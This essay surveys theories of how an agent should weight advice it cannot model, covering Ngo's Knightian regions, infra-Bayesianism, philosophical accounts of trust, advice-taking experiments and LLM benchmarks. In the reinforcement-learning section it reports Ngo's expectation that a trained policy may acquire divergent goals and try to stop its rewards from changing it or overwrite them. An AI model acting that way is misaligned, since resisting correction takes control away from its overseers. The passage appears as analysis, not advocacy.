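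Ngo suggests combining the two perspectives. The agent keeps its ordinary hypotheses, but they have holes for whatever it can neither model nor control, such as an agent much smarter than itself. He calls these holes *Knightian regions*. Knightian uncertainty usually means uncertainty that nobody can quantify, but Ngo thinks something other than probabilities might still measure it.

This goes further than his earlier post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). His example in that post is that people trying to predict scientific progress would probably not have thought of computer science. Someone who suspects they have missed something like this can still adjust their credence to allow for it. On the roads, the agent might think there is a 20% chance that it has overlooked something that makes the adviser's forecasts no better than chance. An apparent reliability of 80%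 then becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%, which the agent can use in Bayes' theorem as before.

In the new essay, the agent has no such figure to adjust, partly because it can't represent what the adviser believes. Another reason is that the meaning of a statement depends on how the speaker expects the listener to interpret it, which in turn depends on what the listener expects of the speaker. A shake of the head means "no" in some countries and "yes" in others, and it communicates only where people expect each other to read it the same way. Total trust doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires the agent to have expectations about the adviser's estimates.

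Ngo instead proposes that the agent take a *relational stance* towards each Knightian region. The agent decides how closely to tie its beliefs and actions to what happens there based on how much it trusts the region.

### Parents, rewards and letters

Ngo's first case is a child with loving and wise parents. Working out which of their claims are true is too hard for a young child, so the child has to judge how trustworthy they are in general, and therefore how much their advice should count against other evidence, such as what the child sees and hears. Ngo thinks adults can take a similar attitude to their instincts, which evolution shaped to help them survive and which they often can't explain.

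The second case comes from reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train AI systems. Training adjusts the system's *policy*, the rule by which it acts, so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Ngo expects a policy to eventually acquire goals that differ from those the rewards represent and then, if it reasons well, to look for ways to stop the rewards from changing it. He asks how it could be rational for a policy to leave its reward signal alone when it is able to overwrite it.

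Ngo argues that the policy must trust the source of the rewards to know things the policy doesn't and to have the policy's interests at heart. The more it trusts the source, the more reluctant it should be to interfere, even when it believes a particular reward will change it for the worse. The robot in the off-switch game also defers to a human who may know better, but it does so by calculating what the human's decision is likely to reveal. Ngo's policy can't make that calculation, because none of its hypotheses describes what the source believes.

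The third case is a pair of letters. The first is from a superintelligent and extremely malevolent devil who will never have any other influence on the reader's world. Ngo says the reader should burn it. He thinks this is hard to justify in Bayesian terms, because the letter is extra information. A Bayesian could read it, allow for the fact that the devil wanted to send exactly these words, and carry on as before.

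But Good's theorem about free information assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly, and the devil would write the letter to make the reader update badly. So the theorem doesn't imply that the reader should open it. Ngo's example shows how much that assumption matters, but it isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

The second letter is from an equally intelligent angel who wishes the reader well. Ngo advises reading it many times in a quiet place and meditating on it, so that it changes the reader's intuitions and values as well as their beliefs. He pictures a mind as a set of layers, and says information should get past the outer ones only if its source is trusted. His term for letting known information sink in is *Knightian updating*, which he notes is hard to reverse.

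One reader objected that opening the devil's letter can't be a Knightian update by this definition, because whoever opens it doesn't yet know its contents. That seems right, but the distinction between layers is still useful. In the road example, the agent could accept the adviser's forecast for today or adopt the adviser's whole method of forecasting. Accepting a bad forecast spoils one trip, but replacing a method that is right 55% of the time with one that is right 45% of the time spoils ten more trips in every hundred. The new method may also make the agent worse at noticing the loss.

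Ngo writes that he doesn't yet know how to define trust formally. He thinks it would be a mistake to look for a measure of "trust-weighted information" like Shannon's measure of information, because trust is part of the relationship between a particular sender and receiver. He expects a formal theory to need a way to represent imprecise beliefs and an account of how the boundaries within a mind form and work.

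### Does this need a new kind of uncertainty?

One critic replied that the letters pose problems of *bounded rationality*, or reasoning with limited time and computing power. On this view, people can't follow the Bayesian rules in a world that contains superintelligences because people are limited, not because the theory of ideal agents has a gap. The critic added that, for all anyone knows, people with limited minds might predict their own futures better by consulting tarot cards. Ngo answered that a superintelligence would have limits too.

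The critic agreed, but distinguished the limits that every reasoner has from rules of thumb that help only weak reasoners. The critic expects clean theories of those limits, with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims with limited computation, as the main example. The critic argued that even a malevolent superintelligence that keeps gaining computing power can't make a reasoner using this method predictably miscalibrated in the long run.

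This protection is weaker than it sounds because it holds only in the limit, and the devil could mislead the agent with a single letter. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the agent knows anything useful. Ngo mentions an agent in an environment that monitors its beliefs and acts to make them false. Unless the agent can fool the environment, the best it can do is assign 50% credence to everything. It would then be perfectly calibrated but unable to choose which road to take.

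Another reader pointed out that game theory already explains why an agent might refuse information. Knowing an opponent's move can leave a player worse off, and so can having an option that others know about. A blackmailer has no reason to write to someone who is known never to open letters. An agent that expects to do worse by learning something should avoid learning it, and an ordinary decision tree can represent that choice.

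This explains how refusing can be rational without any special kind of uncertainty. However, the blackmailer harms the victim by responding to what the victim knows, while the devil's letter harms the reader by changing how the reader thinks. To include the second kind of harm in a decision tree, the agent needs some estimate of how likely and how bad it is.

A third reply reduces how much the agent needs to estimate. It recommends asking what could come through the channel, whoever is at the other end. Suppose that reading a letter gains $B$ if the sender is friendly and loses $H$ if the sender is hostile, and that the agent's credence in a friendly sender is $t$. Reading is worthwhile if $tB>(1-t)H$, which means

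$$t>\frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If the agent could gain 90 or lose 10 by reading the letter, it should read it unless it is at least 90% sure that the sender is hostile. If it could instead gain 10 or lose 90, it should burn the letter unless it is more than 90% sure that the sender is friendly. A rough idea of the sender is therefore often enough, and a precise estimate of the sender's trustworthiness matters most when the possible gain and loss are both large and about equal. The same reply notes that Ngo's letters identify their senders. A real agent may not know whether it is dealing with a devil or an angel, and then it can't use the relational stance to decide whether to burn the letter or meditate on it.

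### Infra-Bayesianism

Ngo also rejects *infra-Bayesianism*, an existing theory of uncertainty about things the agent can't describe. nLab, an online mathematics reference, credits the theory to Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. Kosoy explains in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that research on reinforcement learning almost always assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, although the world is too complex for any model to capture. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world undescribed. For example, it might specify that the north road is open on every odd-numbered day, but not whether it is open on even-numbered days. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions consistent with what it specifies. Under each hypothesis, the agent judges a plan by its lowest expected value across the distributions in the set. It then weights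 the hypotheses by ordinary prior probabilities.

Ngo objects that treating every region of Knightian uncertainty as adversarial has very large downsides, though he says his understanding of the theory is rough. An agent that assumed the worst of every adviser would never take advice.

Defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what all its hypotheses leave open. For example, it doesn't have to plan around an immediate stroke, because one of its hypotheses can cap the chance of one. A hypothesis under which every plan is equally bad also has no effect on its choice. The agent gives priority to hypotheses under which it can earn more, acts on them, and drops them if the results fall short, so the undescribed part of the world keeps shrinking. If some simple policy does well in a Knightian region, then "this policy earns at least this much" is itself a hypothesis that the agent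 can test. They conclude that whatever remains after such learning really does behave like an enemy.

In the road example, "Anyone who follows this adviser arrives on at least 75% of days" is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis that doesn't specify what the adviser believes or wants. The agent can act on it for a few months and keep it if the results are consistent with it. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore weight an adviser without modelling the adviser's mind, much as Hedge does, so Ngo's charge of paranoia seems too strong for ordinary advice.

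The devil's letter is different because the agent can't recover from opening it. Kosoy's theory guarantees good long-run results only if the agent can learn which of its hypotheses are true. A letter that ruins its reader is a trap like those in the previous section, and an agent that tests promising hypotheses first might well open it. To be safe, the agent would need a strong prior suspicion of such letters or a mentor to ask.

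Another reply is that the pessimism comes only from the rule for choosing actions, so an agent could keep the theory's partial hypotheses and its generalised version of Bayes' theorem but choose actions by a different rule. A more sceptical reply is that an infra-Bayesian agent would probably still need impossibly detailed hypotheses to work well, so neither theory is fully usable in practice.

### Trust in place of deliberation

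Some philosophers have also separated trust from the weighing of evidence, but for different reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive *pre-empts* some of a person's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than being added to them. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. On this view, if the adviser is an authority on the roads, an agent that hears "north" should set aside its own forecast of south.

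Following the adviser without reconsidering can be sensible, as in the example of the two roads. If the errors are independent, combining the two forecasts is barely more accurate than using the adviser's alone, so the agent loses almost nothing by ignoring its own. But if it reconsiders whenever they disagree, and overrules the adviser on a random half of those days, it takes the open road 67.5% of the time instead of 80%.

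Under pre-emption, the agent gives the adviser's judgement all the weight and its own none. But on Raz's account, an adviser normally has this authority only if the person does better by following the adviser than by acting on their own judgement. The agent must therefore already have concluded that the adviser is the better guide. It doesn't need to know by how much, so pre-emption demands less than the Bayesian approach.

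Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that doesn't require the trusted thing to have a mind. Nguyen argues that people can trust a climbing rope or the ground by relying on it without asking whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but tests each step and so doesn't trust it. Nguyen thinks that limited beings must often trust in this unquestioning way because they can't check everything. He accepts that there is also the kind of trust most philosophers describe, which is an attitude towards another agent, such as a belief in that agent's goodwill.

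Trust of this kind gives an outside source "a direct line into one's reasoning and agency". This is close to Ngo's idea of letting a message reach the inner layers of the mind. But Ngo's trust depends on what the other agent knows and wants, while Nguyen's can extend to a rope, which has no knowledge or desires. Nguyen also leaves more room for deliberation, since people can reason their way into trusting a source and question that trust later.

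Nguyen treats trust as a general disposition not to question something, and dispositions come in degrees. One could try to derive a weight from this by asking how often the agent should check what the adviser tells it. Suppose that arriving is worth 1 and the agent can phone the roads department, which always knows which road is open. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, a call raises the chance of arriving by 20 percentage points, so the agent should call if the inconvenience is less than 0.2 on the same scale. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.01. How much checking is worthwhile therefore depends on the adviser's reliability, and having the attitude doesn't establish that reliability. The benefit of trust is that the agent no longer has to repeat the calculation every morning.

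### Modelling the claim

John Wentworth takes the opposite view in the forum post *On Trust*, arguing that trust is a poor concept to build on. He finds it odd to say "I decided to trust her", because a person's beliefs should follow from evidence, not from a decision. When he hears a claim, he asks what led the speaker to make it and whether that process tends to produce true claims. If Alice says that a drug prevents cancer because she saw it on the news, he largely ignores her. If she is instead a friend who checks the methods and statistics of medical papers, he takes the claim seriously.

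Wentworth's best guess is that people use "trust" to mean an unspoken contract. Alice promises to tell the truth, the listener promises to believe her, and Alice can expect some punishment if her claim turns out to be false. The contract gives the listener a reason to believe Alice only if it makes her accurate when she otherwise wouldn't be, which Wentworth thinks is rare. Many people who pass on news stories couldn't keep their side however hard they tried. Others don't realise that they have made a contract, and become less confident when someone offers them a bet. A contract also gives Alice a reason to hide her mistake, or to avoid discovering it, once the listener has believed her.

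Several readers answered that trust is an action, not a belief. Someone who has estimated the strength of a rope bridge still has to decide whether to cross. Another reader defined trust as willingness to be vulnerable. Suppose a person is 95% sure that a friend is on their side, and is considering a plan that gains them 1 if the friend is loyal and loses them 30 if the friend betrays them. The plan's expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55, so they should play safe despite their confidence. This distinction explains how someone can "decide" to trust without deciding what to believe, and it is compatible with Wentworth's account of belief.

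Wentworth's method may still help with Ngo's problem, where the agent can't represent its adviser's beliefs, because the model the method requires can be very coarse. Knowing that someone heard a claim on the news is enough to discount it, even without knowing what the journalist believed. A patient who can't follow a doctor's reasoning may know how often that doctor's patients recover. The agent may likewise be able to estimate how often its adviser is right, so Ngo's argument doesn't rule out probabilities in general.

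The argument is more convincing when applied to an adviser who can predict how the agent will judge them. A devil could be honest while the agent was tracking the accuracy of its advice, then lie when the stakes were high. Formal models of biased advice cover some such cases, but they require the agent to have beliefs about what the adviser wants.

### What weight the adviser gets

Suppose the agent again forecasts that the southern road is open, and an adviser it can't model says the northern one is. On Ngo's account, the agent should go north if it trusts the adviser enough. But he doesn't specify how much trust is enough, or how to compare it with the agent's confidence in its own forecast. If the agent could rank the adviser above itself, it would know which road to take, but not whether to pay 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if the northern road is open, or what to do if several less trusted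 advisers all said "south".

The table assumes independent errors. An agent can replace the missing probability with a range. If it plans for the worst case, it compares the lowest success rate it could have by always following the adviser with the 55% it gets on its own.

| What the agent knows about how often the adviser is right | Credence in north after hearing "north" | Lowest success rate if it always follows the adviser | Worst-case policy |
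|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 80% | 77% | 80% | Follow the adviser |
| Between 60% and 95% | 55% to 94% | 60% | Follow the adviser |
| Between 50% and 95% | 45% to 94% | 50% | Rely on itself |
| Nothing | 0% to 100% | 0% | Rely on itself |

The agent can therefore choose a policy using only the lower end of the range, without an exact estimate. In the second row, it would follow the adviser even if it didn't know whether the true figure was 60% or 95%. In the last row, it ignores the angel as well as the devil, which is the drawback that worries Ngo.

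The third row also shows a difficulty with worst-case reasoning, because the agent's choice depends on when it does the calculation, even though the evidence is the same. If the agent fixes its policy in advance, it relies on itself and goes south. If it compares the worst cases after hearing both forecasts, it goes north, because north has at least a 45% chance of being open, while south may have as little as 6%.

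A Bayesian who knows nothing about the adviser avoids this by averaging over the adviser's possible success rates. If every rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, the adviser's first forecast has no weight, and the agent goes south with 55% credence. The adviser's weight starts to rise or fall once the outcomes of some forecasts are known.

The child in Ngo's first case can do something similar. It can't check what its parents tell it about electricity, but it can check whether the stove was hot and whether the dog did bite. If they are right about such things much more often than the child is, it has reason to put the lower end of the range above its own success rate. To apply this to electricity, the child must assume that its parents are about as reliable on matters it can't check as on those it can.

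## Whether an agent can tell how reliable it and its advisers are

An agent often can't check any of its adviser's claims. It then has to estimate the adviser's reliability with the same judgement it has reason to distrust. Every rule for weighting guidance depends on that estimate, or at least on a view about whether the agent or the adviser predicts better.

Judging an adviser's reliability leads to a regress. To weight the adviser's forecasts, the agent needs to know how often they are right. If it compares them with its own forecasts, it needs to know how often its own are right. If it asks a third party, it needs to know how well the third party judges forecasters, and so on.

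A formula in Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, shows how little the comparison reveals by itself. Suppose the agent is right with probability $a$ and the adviser with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b).$$

If an agent is right 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree 53% of the time. The rate is the same if the agent is right 80% of the time and the adviser 55%, or if they are right 45% and 20% of the time. So the agent can't learn from their rate of agreement alone, however long the record, which of them predicts better or whether either does better than chance.

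### Ways to stop the regress

Outside feedback stops the regress because outcomes don't depend on anyone's judgement. Suppose an agent knows that either it or its adviser is right 55% of the time and the other is right 80% of the time, but not which is which. When they agree, the outcome doesn't help the agent tell who is better. When they disagree and the adviser turns out to be right, the odds that the adviser is the better forecaster rise by a factor of 3.3. Three such cases in a row take the odds from even to 35 to 1. A few outcomes can therefore settle which forecaster is better, even though no amount of agreement can, provided that those cases are similar to the ones the agent will face later.

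An agent without outcome data can start from a prior over its own error rate. It might know, for example, that people who forecast from the same kind of map are usually right 55% of the time. It can then solve the formula for the adviser's accuracy, but the answer depends heavily on the prior. The table shows what an agent would infer from an agreement rate of 53%.

| Agent's belief about its own accuracy | Inferred accuracy of the adviser |
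|---|---|
| 53% | 100% |
| 55% | 80% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 54% |

An overconfident agent dismisses a good adviser because it blames the adviser for their disagreements. Even an agent with the right prior learns slowly from whether the adviser agrees with it. To estimate the adviser's accuracy with a standard error of 10 percentage points, it needs about 2,500 days of agreement and disagreement, compared with about 16 days of outcomes.

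The agent can also bring in an independent check. Suppose a third forecaster is right 70% of the time, and all three make independent errors. The agent agrees with the adviser on 53% of days and with the third forecaster on 52%, while those two agree with each other on 62%. Define a forecaster's *edge* as twice its accuracy minus one, so that guessing has an edge of 0 and perfect accuracy an edge of 1. For each pair, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges. Those products are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.24, so the square of the agent's own edge is

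$$\frac{0.06\times0.04}{0.24}=0.01.$$

The agent's edge is therefore 0.1, meaning it is right 55% of the time. It has learned this without seeing any outcomes. But it has to assume that the three forecasters usually do better than chance, because the agreement rates would be the same if each were wrong as often as it is now right. It also needs thousands of days to tell an agreement rate of 52% from 50%, and the calculation fails if any of the forecasters share a source.

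### Agreement weighted by confidence

An agent whose forecasts are poor on average may still know which of them are good. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use this knowledge to judge advisers, and call the method the *agreement-in-confidence heuristic*. If a person is sure of an answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, and the person should trust that adviser less in future. If the person was nearly guessing, the disagreement is little evidence against the adviser. The 2019 preprint of their paper gives the example of a person who is 80% sure of an answer when an adviser disagrees. If that confidence is calibrated, there is a 20% chance that the adviser was right, but someone who only counts agreements would treat that chance as zero.

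Suppose the agent on the roads is certain of its forecast on the 10% of days when it has seen the junction, and guesses on the rest. It is still right 55% of the time overall. On the days when it is certain, an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with it 80% of the time, so the agent can estimate the adviser's accuracy from how often they agree on those days. It needs about 160 days in total to reach the standard error that took 2,500 days when it counted agreement on all days.

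The agent can also learn in this way that the adviser is more reliable than it is. The rate of agreement alone can never show this, because even a perfect adviser agrees with the agent only as often as the agent is right. However, the method works only if the agent's confidence varies and tracks its accuracy, so it doesn't help the overconfident agent that says 90% every day.

### The experiments

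Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea in three experiments. In each trial, a participant briefly saw two boxes of dots, chose the one with more dots and said how confident they were. A virtual adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could revise both the answer and the confidence. The program adjusted the difficulty so that participants' first answers were right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual trials. Pescetelli and Yeung measured trust by asking participants to rate the advisers and by recording how far each piece of advice shifted participants' confidence.

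The first experiment had 46 participants and four advisers whose errors were independent of the participants'. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. One adviser in each pair was calibrated, so it was always right when it claimed to be sure. Over 500 trials, participants gave higher ratings to the accurate and calibrated advisers and followed them more, with no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback. Among the 23 people without feedback, the differences in ratings between advisers fell just short of significance, but the differences in influence were significant. This is fair evidence that people can learn about independent advisers without feedback. It doesn't show that they learn as well as with feedback, because a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

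In the second experiment, also with 46 participants, the advisers' errors were no longer independent of the participants'. The experimenters set each adviser's accuracy and rate of agreement separately. A participant's first answer had a 70% chance of being right before the adviser's response was known. The last two columns below follow from the design and show the chance once it was known.

| Adviser's accuracy | Agreement with the participant | Participant's chance of being right if the adviser agrees | If the adviser disagrees |
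|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

The adviser in the third row shares the participant's mistakes. It agrees slightly more often when the participant is wrong than when they are right, so its agreement should make the participant a little less confident.

Participants without feedback rated the advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, explaining about 20% of the variation in ratings compared with 6% for agreement. Agreement still affected ratings in this group, even though the feedback showed that the agreeing advisers were no more accurate. Without feedback, accurate advisers shifted participants' confidence slightly more than inaccurate ones. The heuristic predicts this, because an accurate adviser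 agrees more often when the participant is right, and people tend to be more confident when they are right.

The third experiment tested the role of confidence directly, with 48 participants in the analysis. Each of three advisers was right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant on 58% of trials. The advisers differed only in how their agreement varied with the participant's confidence on trials where the participant's first answer was right. On those trials, a "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80% of the time when the participant was confident and 60% when the participant was unsure. An "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and an unbiased one agreed 70% of the time regardless of confidence.

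With feedback, participants rated the anti-bias adviser highest. This makes sense because support for a right answer is most useful to someone who might otherwise abandon it. Without feedback, they rated the bias-sharing adviser highest. A person who only counted agreements would have rated all three the same, so this partly supports the idea that people use their own confidence. But the bias-sharing adviser's lead over the anti-bias adviser wasn't significant, and the unbiased adviser unexpectedly came last. In the preprint, a model that weighted agreement by confidence also predicted participants' final confidence better than one that counted agreements, but only very slightly.

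### How shared mistakes earn trust

The same distortion appears in a simple example about roads. Suppose the agent is right on 55 days out of 100 and has two advisers. A bus driver is right on 80 days, and her errors are independent of the agent's. A neighbour forecasts from the same outdated map as the agent. The neighbour agrees with the agent on 52 of the 55 days when the agent is right and 37 of the 45 days when it is wrong, so the neighbour is right on 60 days.

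| | Bus driver | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 80% | 60% |
| Agrees with the agent | 53% | 89% |
| Accuracy inferred by an agent that thinks it is right 90% of the time | 54% | 99% |

The overconfident agent ends up following the neighbour almost without question and ignoring the bus driver. An agent that knows it is right only 55% of the time has some protection against this mistake. An adviser whose errors were independent of the agent's could agree with it on at most 55% of days, so agreement on 89% of days is a clear sign that the neighbour uses the same source as the agent.

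Weighting agreement by confidence doesn't solve this problem. Suppose again that the agent is certain, and right, on 10 of the 100 days, and that the neighbour agrees at the same rate on all the days when the agent is right. The neighbour then gets about 95% of the certain days right and the bus driver 80%, so the agent still prefers the neighbour. The estimate is correct for those days, but on the other 90, when the agent needs help, the neighbour is right only 56% of the time. An adviser who relies on the same information as the agent does well when that information is good, which is also when the agent can check the adviser.

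Poor judges also gain less from the method when their advisers are independent. In Pescetelli and Yeung's computer simulations, agents with noisy perception came to trust accurate and inaccurate advisers to a similar degree. According to the preprint, discounting advice according to learned trust made accurate agents more accurate but did not improve inaccurate ones.

### How much weight people give advice

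Psychologists measure reliance on advice about quantities by the *weight of advice*, which is the shift a person makes divided by the shift that the advice calls for:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

The weight a person gives to advice is the fraction of the way they move from their first estimate to the adviser's, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it. Someone who first thinks a drive will take 75 minutes, hears 65 and settles on 72 has moved 3 minutes out of 10, so the weight is 0.3. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, give about 0.3 as the usual average.

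The most recent pooled estimates are somewhat higher. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 participants. People moved 37% of the way towards advice when the description of the adviser did not indicate quality, 32% when it suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. This information about the adviser was the only factor that independently predicted how far people moved.

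Giving one's own estimate too much weight is called *egocentric discounting*. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* cites Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) for the finding that people typically give their own estimate 70–80% of the weight. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each should give the other's estimate 50%. The next table shows how much error results from different weights, using the standard deviations from the earlier example of combining estimates.

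| Weight on the adviser | Error size if both have errors of size 1 | Error size if the agent's errors are 3 and the adviser's are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.32 | 0.75 | 2.06 |
| 0.37 | 0.73 | 1.93 |
| 0.48 | 0.71 | 1.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The weight people usually give advice, 0.37, is almost as good as the best weight when an agent and its adviser are equally reliable, but it doubles the error when the agent is much less reliable than its adviser. People do adjust somewhat. Jaquiery describes a 2011 study by Soll and Mannes in which participants estimated basketball teams' scoring averages. Those with more accurate advisers gave the advice more weight, but still less than they gave their own estimates.

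Jaquiery's simulations suggest why a general habit of discounting advice might be useful. Each simulation ran for 100 generations of 1,000 agents. An agent made 60 decisions, each time combining its own estimate with another agent's, and then reproduced in proportion to its accuracy. Offspring inherited the weight their parent gave its own estimate, with occasional small mutations. The agents got no feedback and couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones, so they could only evolve a single weight for all advice.

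Agents evolved to discount advice in three settings. In one, the advice was noisier than the agent's own estimate, and about 30% extra noise led agents to put 70–80% of the weight on their own estimates, as in experiments. In another, some agents exaggerated their confidence and others didn't, and each interpreted the other's advice using its own confidence scale. These agents discounted advice even though they were equally skilled on average and trying to help.

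In the remaining setting, advisers occasionally gave badly misleading answers. Jaquiery reports that misleading advice only 0.6–0.9% of the time was enough for self-weights to reach 70–80%. Weights that high are hard to reconcile with the description of the model. If the misleading answers are off by about four times the usual error, the best self-weight at the 0.9% rate is only about 53%. The general result is still plausible, since rare but very bad advice is a reason for some caution.

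These simulations support discounting advice by default when an agent is as good as its typical adviser and knows nothing about the particular adviser it has, but not when it has evidence that it is worse than its advisers.

### Language models with stated reliabilities

Chu and Huang (2026) remove the regress in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* by telling language models how reliable their partners are. They gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or do without it. The prompts include all the costs and probabilities, so the best choice can be calculated exactly.

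In one scenario, a model has three jobs to assign. It can delegate each job to a partner or pay 3.5 for a backup that always succeeds. The probability that the partner is good at jobs of type X is 0.7. It succeeds at them 90% of the time if it is good at them and 30% of the time if it isn't. If it succeeds at the first job, which is of type X, the probability that it is good at them rises to 0.875. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting this probability to 0.5, so overall it falls to 0.725. This gives the partner a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job, which is also of type X. Failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, which is less than the cost of the backup. If the partner had failed at the first job, delegating the last one would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the backup would be better.

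The table shows the overall results and two kinds of choice that matter for learning about a partner. A test is unnecessary if it uses more resources than it is expected to save.

| Model | Correct decisions | Scenarios with all three correct | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Paid a little more now to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
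| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |

Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 had no expected benefit even before counting their cost. The last column concerns feedback that an agent gets by relying on someone. In one scenario, two advisers suggest different routes. Reserving both routes has a slightly lower expected cost in the first round than following one adviser (1.837 versus 1.860), but a model that reserves both learns only whether at least one worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Claude Sonnet 5 usually missed such opportunities, but it bought the same kind of information in all seven matched scenarios that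 offered it as an explicit audit.

For some scenarios, Chu and Huang also supplied the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, updated on everything observed so far. This should help if the models' main difficulty is estimating reliability. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. So an agent can have the right estimate of an adviser's reliability and still rely on it too much or too little. The study gives no direct evidence about reliance under low confidence, because Chu and Huang did not vary how confident the models were in their own answers.

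### Language models that must judge their peers

In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), the models have to estimate reliability themselves. They see a question, their peers' answers to it, and the same peers' answers to several earlier questions. They aren't told which of the earlier answers were right.

Zhou and colleagues gave small models two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and trained the models with rewards for correct final answers. After training, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 86.5% of maths questions correctly when it could see the peers' reasoning. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles, so that the one with the good record was now wrong. The model's accuracy fell only to 81.1%, much less than it should have if the model had relied on the peers' records, so it had mostly judged their current answers. When both peers were wrong, it scored 48.7%,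 compared with 64.9% for a version trained to answer alone, so bad advice led it to give wrong answers to questions that it could have got right.

The proposed remedy has two steps. The model first sees only the history, profiles each peer and names the most reliable one. It then sees its profiles, the current question and the peers' answers, but not the history. This prevents it from rating a peer most reliable because of a persuasive answer to the current question.

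The main tests used four peers and five earlier questions. In the natural setting, the peers were one strong model and three weak ones, all trying to answer correctly. In the deceptive setting, one peer was always right and the other three gave plausible but wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult general-knowledge and reasoning questions, when they saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning.

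| Model | Alone | Natural peers, no history | Natural peers, with profiles | Deceptive peers, no history | Deceptive peers, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0 | 67.8 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 82.2 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
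| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 82.2 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 96.7 |

The gains with deceptive peers are consistent across models, but the gains with natural peers are less certain because the test had only 90 questions and many of the differences were only three or four questions. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing over answering alone in the natural setting, where the strong peer was also Gemini 3 Flash. A second test used only 40 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On this test, Qwen 3-4B scored 55% alone, 42.5% with natural peers and no history, and 70% with profiles.

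A model that has trouble judging its peers' current answers can still learn from judging their old ones, because its mistakes partly cancel out over several questions. Suppose one peer is always right and another is always wrong. An agent compares them on five questions, each with two possible answers, and prefers the peer it agrees with more often. If the agent is right 70% of the time, it picks the better peer 84% of the time. If it is right only 55% of the time, it picks the better peer 59% of the time and needs about 100 questions to reach 84%. As with agreement between people, this works only if the peers don't share the agent's mistakes.

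Zhou and colleagues trained the smallest models, Qwen 3-4B and 8B, with a reward for correctly naming the most reliable peer, so these models got feedback during training instead of during use. A model that relies on profiles of its peers can also make mistakes if a peer changes. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40% when the peers swapped roles.

### Choosing a rule when reliability is uncertain

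When an agent can observe outcomes, these results favour rules that use them. Hedge sets its weights from outcomes alone, so it works as well for a poor judge of reliability as for a good one. If outcomes are hard to check, the agent should check them on days when it and its adviser disagree, because it can learn which of them is better only on those days. In the road example, the agent would disagree with the bus driver on almost half of days but with the neighbour on only about one day in nine. This is another reason to consult advisers who use different sources.

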